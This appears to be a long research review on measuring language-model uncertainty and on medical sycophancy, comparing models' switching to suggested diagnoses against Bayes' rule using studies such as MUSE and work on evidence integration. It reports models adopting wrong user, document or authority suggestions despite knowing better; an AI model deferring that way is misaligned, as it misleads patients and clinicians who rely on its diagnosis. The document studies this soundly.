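Newer models' stated confidence matches their accuracy more closely on average. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, tested six models on 2,000 medical exam questions. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was about 6 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, and 13 for GPT-4o. Averaged across models, the gap ranged from 4 points for questions about skin to 14 for social and preventive medicine.

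A small gap between confidence and accuracy doesn't make the ratings informative about single cases, though. The six models answered 85% to 91% of the questions correctly. A model with 90% accuracy that always rated its confidence at 90 would have no gap, but its ratings wouldn't help identify the wrong answers. The exam questions also weren't selected for rarity, and Jiang and colleagues found severe overconfidence on ultra-rare diseases.

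Semantic entropy extends answer entropy to free text, where "heart failure" and "the heart is failing" should count as one answer. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues had each model answer each question ten times. Software grouped two answers together if each implied the other, and the researchers computed the entropy of the groups. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy based on exact wording and 0.70 for P(True).

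The software can group answers wrongly. In one of their examples, it treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers, which made the model look unsure of a date it could give correctly. "Amyloidosis" and "hereditary transthyretin amyloidosis" would pose the same problem in a diagnostic test. With long answers, each may form its own group, and *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (2025) points out that the score then stays the same regardless of their content. For ten answers, it would always be 3.32 bits. Asking for the name of one disease avoids much of this problem.

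Testoni and Calixto compared uncertainty measures on 1,810 clinical questions with ten open models, and this kind of entropy did best overall. However, ranking answers well didn't guarantee realistic confidence. The smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B, had the highest AUROC of the models they compared in detail, but its entropy-based confidence was among the furthest from its actual accuracy.

Hidden-state probes might in principle detect uncertainty that a model's answer doesn't express. But *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) describes a probe that gave the highest possible score to a plausible wrong answer. The question concerned a 62-year-old with osteoarthritis of the hands, and the wrong answer gave the cause as an immune attack on the cartilage, which would have been a reasonable explanation for rheumatoid arthritis.

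### The same wrong answer every time

A model with a knowledge gap can still give the same wrong answer every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls these mistakes self-consistent errors. Each model in the study answered short questions from SciQ (science) and TriviaQA (general knowledge), giving one answer per question at a temperature of zero and 15 more at 0.5. A wrong answer counted as self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing. Across nine Qwen and Llama models, the larger ones made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more.

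Tan and colleagues then tested how well the usual measures separate each kind of error from correct answers. The table gives the AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ.

| Measure | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Average token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Hidden-state probe | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Probe combined with a second model | 0.94 | 0.87 |

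Semantic entropy fell below chance because correct answers sometimes vary, while self-consistent errors, by definition, hardly vary. The researchers had selected the errors for their consistency, so this result was nearly guaranteed. The lower scores of the other measures are more informative. Even a probe trained on the model's internal activity lost much of its accuracy.

The low temperature probably inflated the number of errors that Tan and colleagues classed as self-consistent. If a model's probabilities are 90% for one answer and 10% for another, 15 draws at a temperature of 1 will all give the more likely answer about 21% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities become about 99% and 1%, and all 15 draws match about 83% of the time.

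Wang and colleagues found many such errors in medicine. Qwen3-8B gave the same answer all eight times on 59% of MedQA questions, and 13.4% of those unanimous answers were wrong. On the specialist questions of MedXpertQA, it was unanimous on 29%, and 79% of those answers were wrong. The model was therefore unanimously wrong on about 8% of all MedQA questions and 23% of all MedXpertQA questions. Eight answers are too few to show that the model had no doubt, and a larger model would presumably make fewer errors. Still, unanimity was a poor guide to knowledge on the harder questions, which are probably closer to rare-disease diagnosis.

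Models also differ greatly in how consistently they answer a repeated question, for reasons that may have little to do with knowledge. Guo and colleagues report that Gemma 3 27B gave the same answer every time on about 90% of questions, while Olmo 3.1 32B and Mistral 3.2 24B did so on only 20% to 30% in some question sets. Ding analysed runs in which students asked OpenAI models each question 50 times. On 77% of the GPQA questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers were the same, but the majority answer was wrong on 48% of those questions. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini answered less consistently but was about as accurate. Ding suggests that training on human preferences may concentrate a model's probability on one answer without making that answer more likely to be right, but didn't test this.

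Reasoning appears to have a similar effect. Althoubi compared two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off, using five sets of mathematics and science questions. In all ten comparisons, two randomly chosen wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the 8-billion-parameter model on GPQA, the chance of a match rose from 65% to 77%. The models also made fewer errors with reasoning on, so the errors being compared differed between the two settings, but the increase remained when Althoubi used only questions that the model got wrong at least twice in both settings. The same low entropy is therefore weaker evidence of knowledge with reasoning on than with it off.

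### When zero entropy hides a complete gap

For example, a 45-year-old man with alkaptonuria, a rare inherited disease in which an acid builds up and damages cartilage, might have a stiff back, worn-out knees, bluish-black patches on his ears, and urine that turns dark if left standing. A model that has learned nothing about alkaptonuria may diagnose osteoarthritis, the common wear of the joints, and treat the dark urine and ear patches as incidental. If asked 100 times, it could answer "osteoarthritis" every time.

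The invented numbers in this table show what might happen to the model's entropy as it learned more.

| What the model has learned about alkaptonuria | Answers "alkaptonuria" | Answers "osteoarthritis" | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 100 | 0 bits |
| A little | 20 | 80 | 0.72 bits |
| Enough to consider it seriously | 50 | 50 | 1 bit |
| Nearly everything it needs | 95 | 5 | 0.29 bits |
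| Everything it needs | 100 | 0 | 0 bits |

Entropy first rises with knowledge and then falls. The model in the first row has the largest knowledge gap but the same entropy as the model in the last row. A study that sorted cases by entropy alone would put both in its "certain" group. If the first model then switched to a user's diagnosis, the study would count the switch as agreement in spite of certainty, which Guo and colleagues call pure sycophancy, even though the knowledge gap may have caused it. If models with large gaps switch more readily than informed ones, the study would overestimate sycophancy and underestimate the effect of knowledge gaps.

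Researchers disagree about what entropy measures. Guo and colleagues use it as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. *Semantic Energy* (2025) argues that semantic entropy captures only aleatoric uncertainty and misses a lack of knowledge, and gives the example of a model that produces the same wrong answer five times and so has zero entropy. Neither label fits every case, because entropy measures how divided the model is between answers, whatever the reason. The haemophilia model has some entropy even though it has no knowledge gap, while the alkaptonuria model has a gap that entropy misses entirely. A gap can also make the answers vary, as in the middle rows of the table.

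How divided a model's answers are before the user speaks is a reasonable measure of how easily the model might be swayed, whether the division comes from ignorance or an incomplete description. To show that a knowledge gap is responsible, researchers also need evidence of what the model knows.

### Testing knowledge directly

The simplest measure to add is accuracy, so that for each case researchers record how often the model gave the confirmed diagnosis as well as how much its answers varied. Low entropy with high accuracy suggests that the model has learned about the disease, at least when the case is new to it and the options don't reveal the answer. If accuracy is low despite low entropy, the model is consistently giving wrong diagnoses, which is the alkaptonuria problem. Models differ in how readily they repeat an answer, so comparing one model's entropy across diseases is safer than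 comparing entropy between models.

Accuracy alone doesn't show why a model got a case wrong. The model may lack knowledge of the disease, or it may be able to describe the disease but fail to suggest it as a diagnosis, as happened with many of the diseases that Groza and colleagues tested. To find out which, a researcher can name the disease in a separate conversation and ask for its typical findings, its cause and the results that would rule it out. The model has a knowledge gap if it can't answer; otherwise, the researcher can present the case again with a decisive test result added, to see whether the model can apply its knowledge.

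The model's knowledge of the suggested disease needs the same test, because entropy and accuracy are poor measures of it. In the phaeochromocytoma example, a model that correctly answered "panic attacks" every time would have zero entropy and perfect accuracy whether or not it knew how to rule out the tumour.

A second model can help flag errors that the first one repeats. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeatedly gave the same wrong answer. The overlap could be larger for rare diseases, where many models may have missed the same scarce literature. In an exploratory comparison, Ding found that some GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than expected by chance.

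Wang and colleagues challenged unanimous answers, meaning those a model gave every time it was asked. They had the model write search queries for evidence against its answer, retrieved documents, and asked the question eight more times with those documents in view. Depending on the question set, Qwen3-8B changed its majority answer in 14.0% to 26.5% of cases where it had been unanimously wrong, and in 3.3% to 5.5% where it had been unanimously right. Telling the model to play devil's advocate, without documents, changed none of the 746 unanimous answers on MedQA. The changes therefore seem to have come mostly from the documents, but even with them, at least 73% of the unanimously wrong answers on each question set stayed the same.

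This challenge is useful for finding errors, but it would be a poor measure of uncertainty in a study of adoption. It measures how readily a model abandons its answer when challenged, which is close to the behavior the study is meant to explain. A model that strongly tends to agree might defer to the documents for the same reason it defers to a user. Researchers can largely avoid this problem by asking about the disease itself in a separate conversation, where the model has no diagnosis to defend.

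## When adopting a user's diagnosis is reasonable

A diagnosis suggested by a doctor or patient is evidence, because people tend to name the right disease more often than chance. How far that evidence should move a model depends on how reliable the person is and how sure the model was beforehand. A model with no firm answer should adopt the suggested diagnosis more often than a well-informed one, even if training made neither of them prone to agreeing with users.

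### The benchmark

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising probabilities when new evidence arrives. It is simplest in terms of odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Here the odds compare the user's diagnosis with the model's own. The likelihood ratio is the chance that the user would suggest this diagnosis if it were right, divided by the chance that the user would suggest it if the model's diagnosis were right.

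Suppose a patient has one of four diseases. The user picks the right one 60% of the time, and the user's mistakes are split evenly among the other three, at 13.3% each. If the model favours disease A and the user suggests disease B, the likelihood ratio of B over A is 60 divided by 13.3, or 4.5. The table applies this ratio to two models.

| | Confident model | Unsure model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of A before the suggestion | 90% | 40% |
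| Probability of B before the suggestion | 5% | 25% |
| Odds of B against A before | 0.056 | 0.625 |
| Odds of B against A after | 0.25 | 2.8 |
| Probability of A after the suggestion | 77% | 21% |
| Probability of B after the suggestion | 19% | 60% |

Although both models give the user's opinion the same weight, the confident model should keep its own diagnosis, A, and the unsure model should switch to the user's diagnosis, B. Switching more often when unsure is therefore not a fault in itself.

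The confident model still shouldn't ignore the user. The probability of B has almost quadrupled to 19%, which is a good reason to recommend testing for B if it is dangerous and easy to test for. An experiment that records only the leading diagnosis would miss this change.

The benchmark also applies to the Fabry example, where the doctor's remark multiplied the odds of amyloidosis by twelve. With four possible diseases and evenly spread mistakes, that increase is right if the doctor is correct 80% of the time. If the doctor is correct 60% of the time, it is nearly three times too large, and the excess is sycophancy.

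All this assumes that the user is as reliable on hard cases as on easy ones. If cases that are hard for the model are also hard for the doctor, who gets only 30% of them right, the likelihood ratio falls to 1.3, and the unsure model should keep A. This could easily happen with rare diseases, which doctors often miss too.

### How much of its first answer a model keeps

Language models don't seem to follow Bayes' rule. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, describe their behaviour with a similar formula, which they call the evidence-integration law:

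log(new odds) = prior weight × log(old odds) + push

The prior weight is how much of its earlier preference the model keeps, and the push is the extra support the suggested answer receives. Bayes' rule is the special case in which the prior weight is one and the push is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. With a weight below one, the model discounts its earlier preference before accounting for the user's reliability.

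To measure the prior weight, Kawada and Kellis gave nine models arithmetic problems and recorded the probability each model assigned to various answers without any hint. They then added a suggested answer to the prompt and recorded the probabilities again, trying several suggestions for each problem. For 4 × 28 + 15, for example, the suggestion might be 137 when the answer is 127. The prior weight is the slope of the new log odds against the old ones, and it was between 0.20 and 0.65 in all nine models.

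With a weight of 0.4, the confident model above switches to B, although it began with 90% on A and the push was exactly right for this user. Its odds of B against A were 1 to 18. Multiplying their logarithm by 0.4 changes them to about 1 to 3.2, and the same push of 4.5 then raises them to 1.4 to 1. The unsure model also switches, at 3.7 to 1.

The lower the weight, the larger the lead that A needs to survive a suggestion from this user.

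| Prior weight | Lead of A over B needed to keep A |
|---|---|
| 1 (Bayes' rule) | 4.5 to 1 |
| 0.85 | 5.9 to 1 |
| 0.65 | 10 to 1 |
| 0.4 | 43 to 1 |
| 0.2 | about 1,800 to 1 |

A low prior weight also reduces the effect of uncertainty. Under Bayes' rule, where the weight is 1, the final odds of B are 11 times as high in the unsure model as in the confident one. With a weight of 0.4, they are 2.6 times as high. Frequent switching by confident models is therefore a clearer sign of a problem than a steep rise in switching as uncertainty grows.

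The weight depended on where the suggestion came from, ranging from 0.30 to 0.85 when a user stated the answer and from 0.00 to 0.44 when a tool such as a calculator appeared to return it. In the example, the confident model switches if its weight is below 0.52, and five of the nine models had a weight below that when a user stated the answer.

Kawada and Kellis measured pushes of 7 to 36 in natural logarithms, much larger than the 1.5 (the logarithm of 4.5) in the example. Some of the difference is reasonable, because an arithmetic problem has many wrong answers and a person is unlikely to give any particular one by accident. If a user is right 60% of the time and otherwise chooses evenly among a thousand wrong numbers, the likelihood ratio is 1,500 and its logarithm is 7.3. But a push of 36 would need a ratio in the thousands of trillions, which no human adviser could justify.

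None of this work involved clinical diagnosis. The study covered twelve open-weight models and eight domains: arithmetic, word problems, systems of equations, logic puzzles, physics, DNA sequences, quantum systems and genetics. The genetics tasks, working out genes from family trees, come closest to medicine. The prior weight varied widely between domains, even within one model. For Llama-3.3-70B it was 0.64 on arithmetic and 0.17 on logic puzzles, so researchers would have to measure it separately for diagnosis.

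The logic puzzles also showed that models can fail to use what they know. Kawada and Kellis asked each model to check wrong solutions in isolation, then suggested the same solutions while the model was solving the puzzle. Qwen3-32B rejected every wrong solution when checking and adopted every one when solving. Each of the twelve models adopted 93% to 100% of the solutions it had rejected. A model that behaved this way in medicine might know that a normal blood test makes phaeochromocytoma very unlikely and still accept a patient's suggestion that they have it. This would look like the result of a knowledge gap, but teaching the model more medicine wouldn't prevent it.

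Reasoning for longer may make models less likely to adopt wrong suggestions. In the physics and DNA tasks, most models wrote almost no reasoning before they answered. The exception, Gemma-4-31B, adopted wrong suggestions 45% of the time when its reasoning was short and 21% when it was long.

A model may also be less likely to change an answer that is visible in the conversation. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city, then showed them advice from a fictitious second model along with that model's accuracy, such as 70%, which gives a likelihood ratio of 70 to 30. Across all kinds of advice, Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first answer and 32.5% when it could not. It also gave too much weight to opposing advice relative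 to supporting advice. A doctor's suggestion could therefore have a different effect in the opening message than after the model has given a diagnosis.

### Informational and normative influence

Psychologists faced a similar problem in studying people. *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) distinguished two reasons for going along with others. Informational influence means accepting what other people say as evidence about reality, and normative influence means conforming to what they expect. A junior doctor who agrees with a consultant may think the consultant is probably right, or may just want to avoid an argument.

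Deutsch and Gerard asked students which of three lines matched a given line in length. Each student first learned the answers of three supposed fellow participants, which were wrong on 24 of 36 trials. Students who sat with the others and spoke aloud copied an average of 7.1 wrong answers. Students who sat behind partitions and pressed buttons copied 5.9. Students behind partitions whose groups were competing for theatre tickets copied 12.5, although the other members' answers were no more reliable. Seven of those 15 students mentioned feeling an obligation to their group.

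The students also copied more errors when they judged the lines from memory (2.6 on average) than when they could see them (2.2). Deutsch and Gerard had predicted this because they expected uncertainty to make people more open to both kinds of influence.

That prediction complicates a comparison by Guo and colleagues, who liken a model's switching when it is certain of its answer to normative influence, and the additional switching that comes with uncertainty to informational influence. If uncertainty also makes people more willing to conform for social reasons, a rise in switching with uncertainty can't by itself show that a model is treating the user's opinion as evidence.

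The same difficulty arises in the theory of model training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses training on human preferences. In its idealised version, the probability of each answer grows exponentially with its score from the preference model. If agreeing answers score higher, training multiplies the odds of agreement by some factor.

Suppose that factor is 4.5. A model that would have agreed with the user 50% of the time before training on approval now agrees 82% of the time, and one that would have agreed 5% of the time now agrees 19% of the time. A very confident model that would have agreed 0.1% of the time still agrees less than 0.5% of the time, so the training barely changes how often it agrees.

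Bayes' rule also required multiplying the odds by exactly 4.5 for a user who was right 60% of the time. A trained bias towards agreement can therefore produce the same pattern of switching as a sensible update at every level of uncertainty. To tell them apart, a researcher can vary how reliable the source is. A Bayesian model would follow more reliable sources more often, but there is no reason to expect a bias towards pleasing the user to depend on the user's accuracy.

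### Approval or too much weight on the context

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) ran a test of this kind. In-context updating means revising an answer because of information in the conversation, such as a document, a tool's output or a user's remark. They argue that this process is generally useful, and that sycophancy about facts is mostly a fault in it, where the model gives an unsupported claim too much weight.

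Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6 on multiple-choice questions from many subjects, using questions the models had already answered correctly. They added a claim supporting a plausible wrong answer to each question and varied who made the claim. The models followed experts and reference works much more often than they followed the user. When the researchers stated how often a source had been right before, the models followed more accurate sources more often. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source.

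Models adopted an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party. This may be due to a habit of pleasing users, but a user might also know more about the question than a stranger does.

Shapira and colleagues also tested whether the audience mattered by telling the models either that the user would see the answer and might reply, or that only an independent grader would see it. The user's wrong claim had about the same effect in both conditions. This is evidence against the idea that the models were seeking approval in the moment, but training on human ratings could still have created a habit that persists when the user won't see the answer. Both conditions also included a statement that only factual correctness would count, which most patients and doctors don't tell a chatbot.

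Audience does seem to matter when a question has no right answer. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) tested six models by having them vote on whether to display a banana or an apple in a meeting room. The prompt gave each model a private preference and said that other participants favoured the other fruit. Four models conformed more when the vote was public than when it was anonymous. Making the vote public barely affected GPT-5.1, but it conformed much more when the prompt added that the vote would affect its later evaluation. Diagnosis is closer to a factual question, though a patient's strong feelings about a disease could make a conversation partly social.

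The strongest evidence for in-context updating is that models that follow users more often also follow good sources more often. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of users' suggestions and Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78%, on a set of questions where half the suggestions were correct and the models had first answered those questions wrongly. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, Opus still adopted only 27%, while Sonnet adopted 98%, so Opus's lower rate with users may not mean that it is less sycophantic. Instructions not to be sycophantic mentioned only the user, but they also made models less likely to follow good sources.

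Shapira and colleagues then studied two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Out of the billions of internal numbers, or weights, in each model, they found the 1,000 that contributed most to sycophantic answers and set them to zero. The models became less sycophantic and did about as well as before on general tests, but they also accepted fewer correct suggestions from experts, reference works and tools. The researchers searched separately for the weights behind updating from reliable sources, and about a third of the 1,000 were the same. Repeating the search for sycophancy with different examples gave an overlap of 70% to 85%, so sycophancy and updating from reliable sources depend on some of the same weights, but not all.

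The two accounts are compatible, since training on approval could have taught models to give too much weight to claims in a conversation. A developer could remove sycophancy without losing anything if it were purely a matter of pleasing users, but if it is part of in-context updating, a careless remedy could produce a model that ignores a specialist's correction. Guo and colleagues similarly think medical assistants should give more weight to their own uncertainty so that an expert can correct them.

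#### Separating the user's share

*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of the change in a model's judgement after reading an opinion depends on the opinion being the user's. Models estimated the probability of an outcome from three versions of a prompt: one with no opinion, one saying that a named third person believed the outcome would happen, and one that replaced that person with "I". The tasks, none of them clinical, were to predict how conversations would end and to judge whether actions were moral and whether behaviour was acceptable in a given country.

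The table shows the change in log odds, first from adding the third person's belief and then from attributing it to the user instead.

| Model | Third person's belief | Extra change for the user's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

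In the smallest model, attributing the belief to the user roughly tripled the odds, while attributing it to the third person made almost no difference. In GPT-4o-mini, most of the change came from including anyone's opinion in the prompt, and attributing that opinion to the user added only about 8% to the odds. Each account of sycophancy therefore seems to fit some models better than others.

Atwell and colleagues also compared the models' answers with Bayes' rule. They asked each model how likely an outcome was at first and how likely a new piece of evidence would be with and without that outcome. They used these estimates to calculate what the model's probability should be after seeing the evidence. The user's opinion usually made the error larger when a model had already changed its probability too much, and tended to make the error smaller when the model had changed it too little. The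 researchers describe the second case as being right for the wrong reason.

This calculation doesn't count the user's opinion as evidence, which is equivalent to giving it a likelihood ratio of one. That may be fair when the user is making a moral judgement about strangers, but it would be too strict when the user is a doctor who has examined the patient. A medical version would need an estimate of how often the user is right.

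#### Prior confidence and supplied text

Earlier work found that models adopt supplied information more readily when they are unsure. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) asked models 1,294 factual questions, including 249 about drug doses, and gave them documents in which the answer had sometimes been altered. For every ten-point rise in the probability of a model's original answer, the chance that it would adopt the document's answer fell by 1 to 4.5 percentage points, depending on the model and subject.

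Those slopes are shallow. Even on the steepest, going from no confidence to complete confidence would reduce adoption by only 45 percentage points. When its own answer had been right, GPT-4o still adopted the document's wrong answer 61% of the time, and Claude Opus, also a 2024 model, did so 31% of the time. A low weight on the models' prior knowledge would produce this pattern, but the confidence scores were raw token probabilities, which may not reflect a model's real uncertainty. The prompt also included an instruction to use the document, so some of the deference was instruction-following.

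The models rejected some documents that gave implausible answers. When asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine in agitated patients, GPT-4o answered 20 mg on its own, while the reference answer was 30 mg. It changed its answer to 45 mg when a document gave that dose, but kept its own answer when the document gave 300 mg. A model may likewise be more likely to adopt a plausible wrong diagnosis than an absurd one.

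### Three hard cases

The benchmark requires a figure for how reliable the user is, which the model has to guess in real conversations. Three kinds of user illustrate how much the benchmark depends on that guess.

#### A specialist who has examined the patient

Suppose the user in the first example is a specialist who is right 90% of the time. The likelihood ratio rises from 4.5 to 27, so the user's diagnosis moves the confident model's odds of B against A from 1:18 to 1.5:1. The model should switch to B, even though it started with 90% on A. An experimenter who had decided in advance that the specialist would be wrong would count this as a failure, although the model had no access to that decision.

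Whether a specialist has examined the patient matters as much as the specialist's title. A specialist who has felt an enlarged spleen or watched the patient walk has information that the model lacks. One who has only read the same summary as the model may have based the diagnosis on findings that the model already counted in its prior odds. That opinion is still evidence, because a specialist may interpret the findings better, but its likelihood ratio should be smaller than the specialist's overall accuracy suggests.

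The model usually can't check who is writing, either. If half the people who claim to be specialists are right 90% of the time and the other half are right 30% of the time, the ratio drops from 27 back to 4.5. Wording alone can have a large effect on models. Kawada and Kellis found that all nine models in their arithmetic tests accepted a wrong answer more often when the user introduced it with "my calculator showed" than with "I believe the answer is."

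#### A patient repeating a forum post

A patient with panic attacks reads a post about phaeochromocytoma, an adrenal tumour, that describes a pounding heart, sweating and sudden fear. These symptoms fit both conditions, so the post could convince people with either that they have the tumour. Suppose it convinces 30% of readers who have the tumour and 20% of readers who have panic attacks. The patient's belief then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5. If the model had put panic attacks at 90% and the tumour at 1%, the odds of the tumour against panic attacks would rise from 1:90 to 1:60. The model should keep its diagnosis and perhaps suggest a blood test for the tumour.

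The patient may also report something more useful, such as very high blood pressure readings on a home monitor during the attacks. A model that changed its answer because of this new clinical finding wouldn't be deferring to the patient's opinion.

Repeating the belief adds nothing under Bayes' rule if the patient has learned nothing new. Under the evidence-integration law, repetition could still sway the model, because the model discounts its earlier preference again with each new message. With a prior weight of 0.4, three messages would reduce the weight of the original preference to 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 0.06. Kawada and Kellis tested pairs of messages and found that the results broadly fitted this pattern when the messages were different, but that the models largely discounted exact repeats. A worried patient who rephrases the same belief several times, like the simulated patients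 in the study by Manoranjan and colleagues, falls between those two conditions.

#### A user who makes the same mistakes as the model

Unlike the user in the example with four diseases, doctors make some mistakes more often than others. They often mistake hereditary transthyretin amyloidosis for ordinary heart failure. If they diagnose ordinary heart failure in 90% of patients who have it and in 70% of those with the amyloidosis, the diagnosis has a likelihood ratio of 90 to 70, or about 1.3, in favor of ordinary heart failure.

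A model that initially assigned 60% probability to amyloidosis and 35% to heart failure should therefore still favor amyloidosis, by odds of 60 to 45. If it instead assumed that a doctor who is right 90% of the time spreads the other 10% evenly over three other diseases, it would use a likelihood ratio of 27. It would then switch to heart failure with great confidence, and be wrong in the kind of case where a second opinion is most valuable.

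Models may be especially vulnerable to a user's wrong diagnosis because they learned medicine from text that doctors wrote, and may have picked up the same confusions. Kawada and Kellis found that a model was most likely to adopt a wrong suggestion when it matched the model's own most common mistake. Gemma-4-31B accepted that mistake 65% of the time, compared with 6% for other wrong answers of similar size. Some of this difference is legitimate, since under Bayes' rule an answer needs less support if the model already gives it a high probability. But the rule also requires giving the user's suggestion less weight when the user and the model tend to make the same mistakes.

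The user's suggested diagnosis may come from another model, and Ding found that different models can make the same mistakes. If a patient takes one chatbot's diagnosis to a second chatbot, the second may confirm it, but the agreement would add little evidence that the diagnosis is correct.

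## How often models switch when they are uncertain

Under Bayes' rule, a model with no firm diagnosis should adopt a user's suggestion more often than a well-informed one. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, published in May 2026, Guo and colleagues measured how closely models follow that pattern. On diagnosis questions, models switched 39.6% of the time on average when their first answers had varied, suggesting uncertainty, and 29.0% of the time when they had given the same answer every time.

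### A new option after the first answer

The test, called MUSE, has two stages, the first of which is the repeated questioning that produced the entropy figures described earlier. Guo and colleagues tested Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 32B, Gemma 3 27B, Mistral 3.2 24B, Olmo 3.1 32B and Granite 4.1 on 3,285 questions from four sets, including the 921 diagnosis questions in MedXpertQA. They tested GPT-5.4 on 300 of those questions.

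In the second stage, the prompt presents an answer the model has not yet seen as an "alternative option". It also repeats the model's original answer, with the instruction to "Re-evaluate the question and make a final decision between" the two. The model replies with a letter, without reasoning first. It can only keep its answer or take the new one, so every switch is an adoption of the new option. The new option is always wrong, but the original answer may be wrong too, so a switch can replace one wrong diagnosis with another.

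In this prompt, nobody claims that the first answer is wrong or that the new one is right, so the main results show how readily a model switches to a diagnosis that someone has merely mentioned.

*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) examined user replies to short factual answers, separating the attitude a reply expresses from the answer it names. Naming an answer moved models whether or not the user also told them they were wrong. Asking again or agreeing with the model almost never corrected an error. A user who states a belief probably has more influence than MUSE's neutral prompt, since the models that Shapira and colleagues tested followed users more often than neutral third parties.

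The entropy in MUSE covers only four of the ten options in each MedXpertQA question. These are the correct diagnosis and three wrong ones drawn at random. The reported values therefore stop near 2 bits, the maximum for four options, rather than 3.32 bits, the maximum for ten. The researchers held back a fifth option to use as the suggestion. They also collected answers to the full ten-option questions and used them to rank the wrong options by how often each model chose them.

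A model can therefore have zero entropy without being certain that the suggested diagnosis is wrong. Suppose a model shown all ten options would answer sarcoidosis half the time and lymphoma the other half. If lymphoma is held back, the model will answer sarcoidosis every time. When the user then suggests lymphoma, the model might switch half the time even if it has no tendency to agree with users. To find the excess adoption, researchers would have to subtract the rate at which the model would have chosen lymphoma over sarcoidosis anyway.

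This problem should be uncommon in the main experiment. Guo and colleagues note that models usually spread their answers over only a few of the ten options, so a randomly drawn wrong option tends to be one the model hardly ever chooses.

### Results on diagnosis and economics

The table shows how often models switched on the MedXpertQA diagnosis questions.

| Model | Zero entropy | Entropy above zero | Difference |
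|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the seven models | 29.0% | 39.6% | 10.6 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 16.6% | 18.1% | 1.5 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24.9% | 48.2% | 23.3 points |

Llama 3.3 70B switched nearly twice as often when its answers had varied. For Granite 4.1, uncertainty made almost no difference. GPT-5.4's small increase could easily be due to chance. If its 300 questions were split evenly between varied and consistent answers, and each question counted once, chance could produce a gap of eight or nine percentage points.

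The zero-entropy switch rate is high for a prompt that gives the model no reason to switch. As the previous sections explained, a model can give the same answer a hundred times and still assign a small probability to another diagnosis, but a wrong diagnosis picked at random should rarely be that one. Under Bayes' rule, merely mentioning it should have a likelihood ratio close to one. A model might still take the mention as a hint, because the examiner added the option after hearing its answer.

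Differences between models are harder to interpret than differences within one model. Gemma repeated its answers far more often than Olmo, so its zero-entropy group must include many questions that were hard for it, while Olmo's presumably includes only the questions that were easiest for it.

Switching rose more steeply with entropy on economics questions, which came from MMLU-Pro, a large collection of exam-style questions on many subjects. This may be because zero entropy is better evidence of knowledge in economics than in medicine. Wang and colleagues found that even a model's unanimous answers on MedXpertQA can be mostly wrong. If the models in MUSE also repeated many mistakes on medical questions, hidden knowledge gaps could raise the switch rate at zero entropy and make the increase with entropy look smaller. Guo and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and the two subjects differ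 in other ways.

### More plausible options and an attending physician

Guo and colleagues repeated the experiment with plausible options, judged by how often each model had chosen them. They held back each model's most frequent wrong answer and put the next three on the first list with the correct diagnosis. Another version used the options each model had chosen least often. For most models and question sets, the plausible options led to more switching at zero entropy and a larger increase in switching as uncertainty rose. The least-chosen options produced about the same switch rate at zero entropy as random ones.

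The result at zero entropy is weaker evidence of sycophancy than it appears. In the plausible version, the suggestion is always the wrong answer the model is most likely to choose, so cases like the sarcoidosis and lymphoma example are no longer unusual. Leaving the main rival out of the first list can make a model look certain. When the rival is added back, the model can choose the answer it might have chosen from the full list anyway.

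Plausibility also changed how GPT-5.4's switching rose with entropy. With plausible options, switching rose quickly at low entropy and then levelled off. With the least popular ones, it stayed low until the model was very uncertain. A sensible reasoner would behave roughly this way, since the less plausible an alternative is, the more doubt it takes for it to overtake the first answer. But on both the diagnosis and the economics questions, GPT-5.4's switching rose more steeply with the least popular options than with random ones, which plausibility alone doesn't explain.

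Another experiment kept the suggestion fixed and changed who made it. In the assertive prompt, the user says "I believe the correct answer is" followed by the new option. In the authoritative prompt, the attending physician, or a panel of senior economists for economics questions, has just reviewed the question and suggested that option. Guo and colleagues report that, across a range of models and question sets, models generally switched more often as the prompt moved from neutral to assertive to authoritative.

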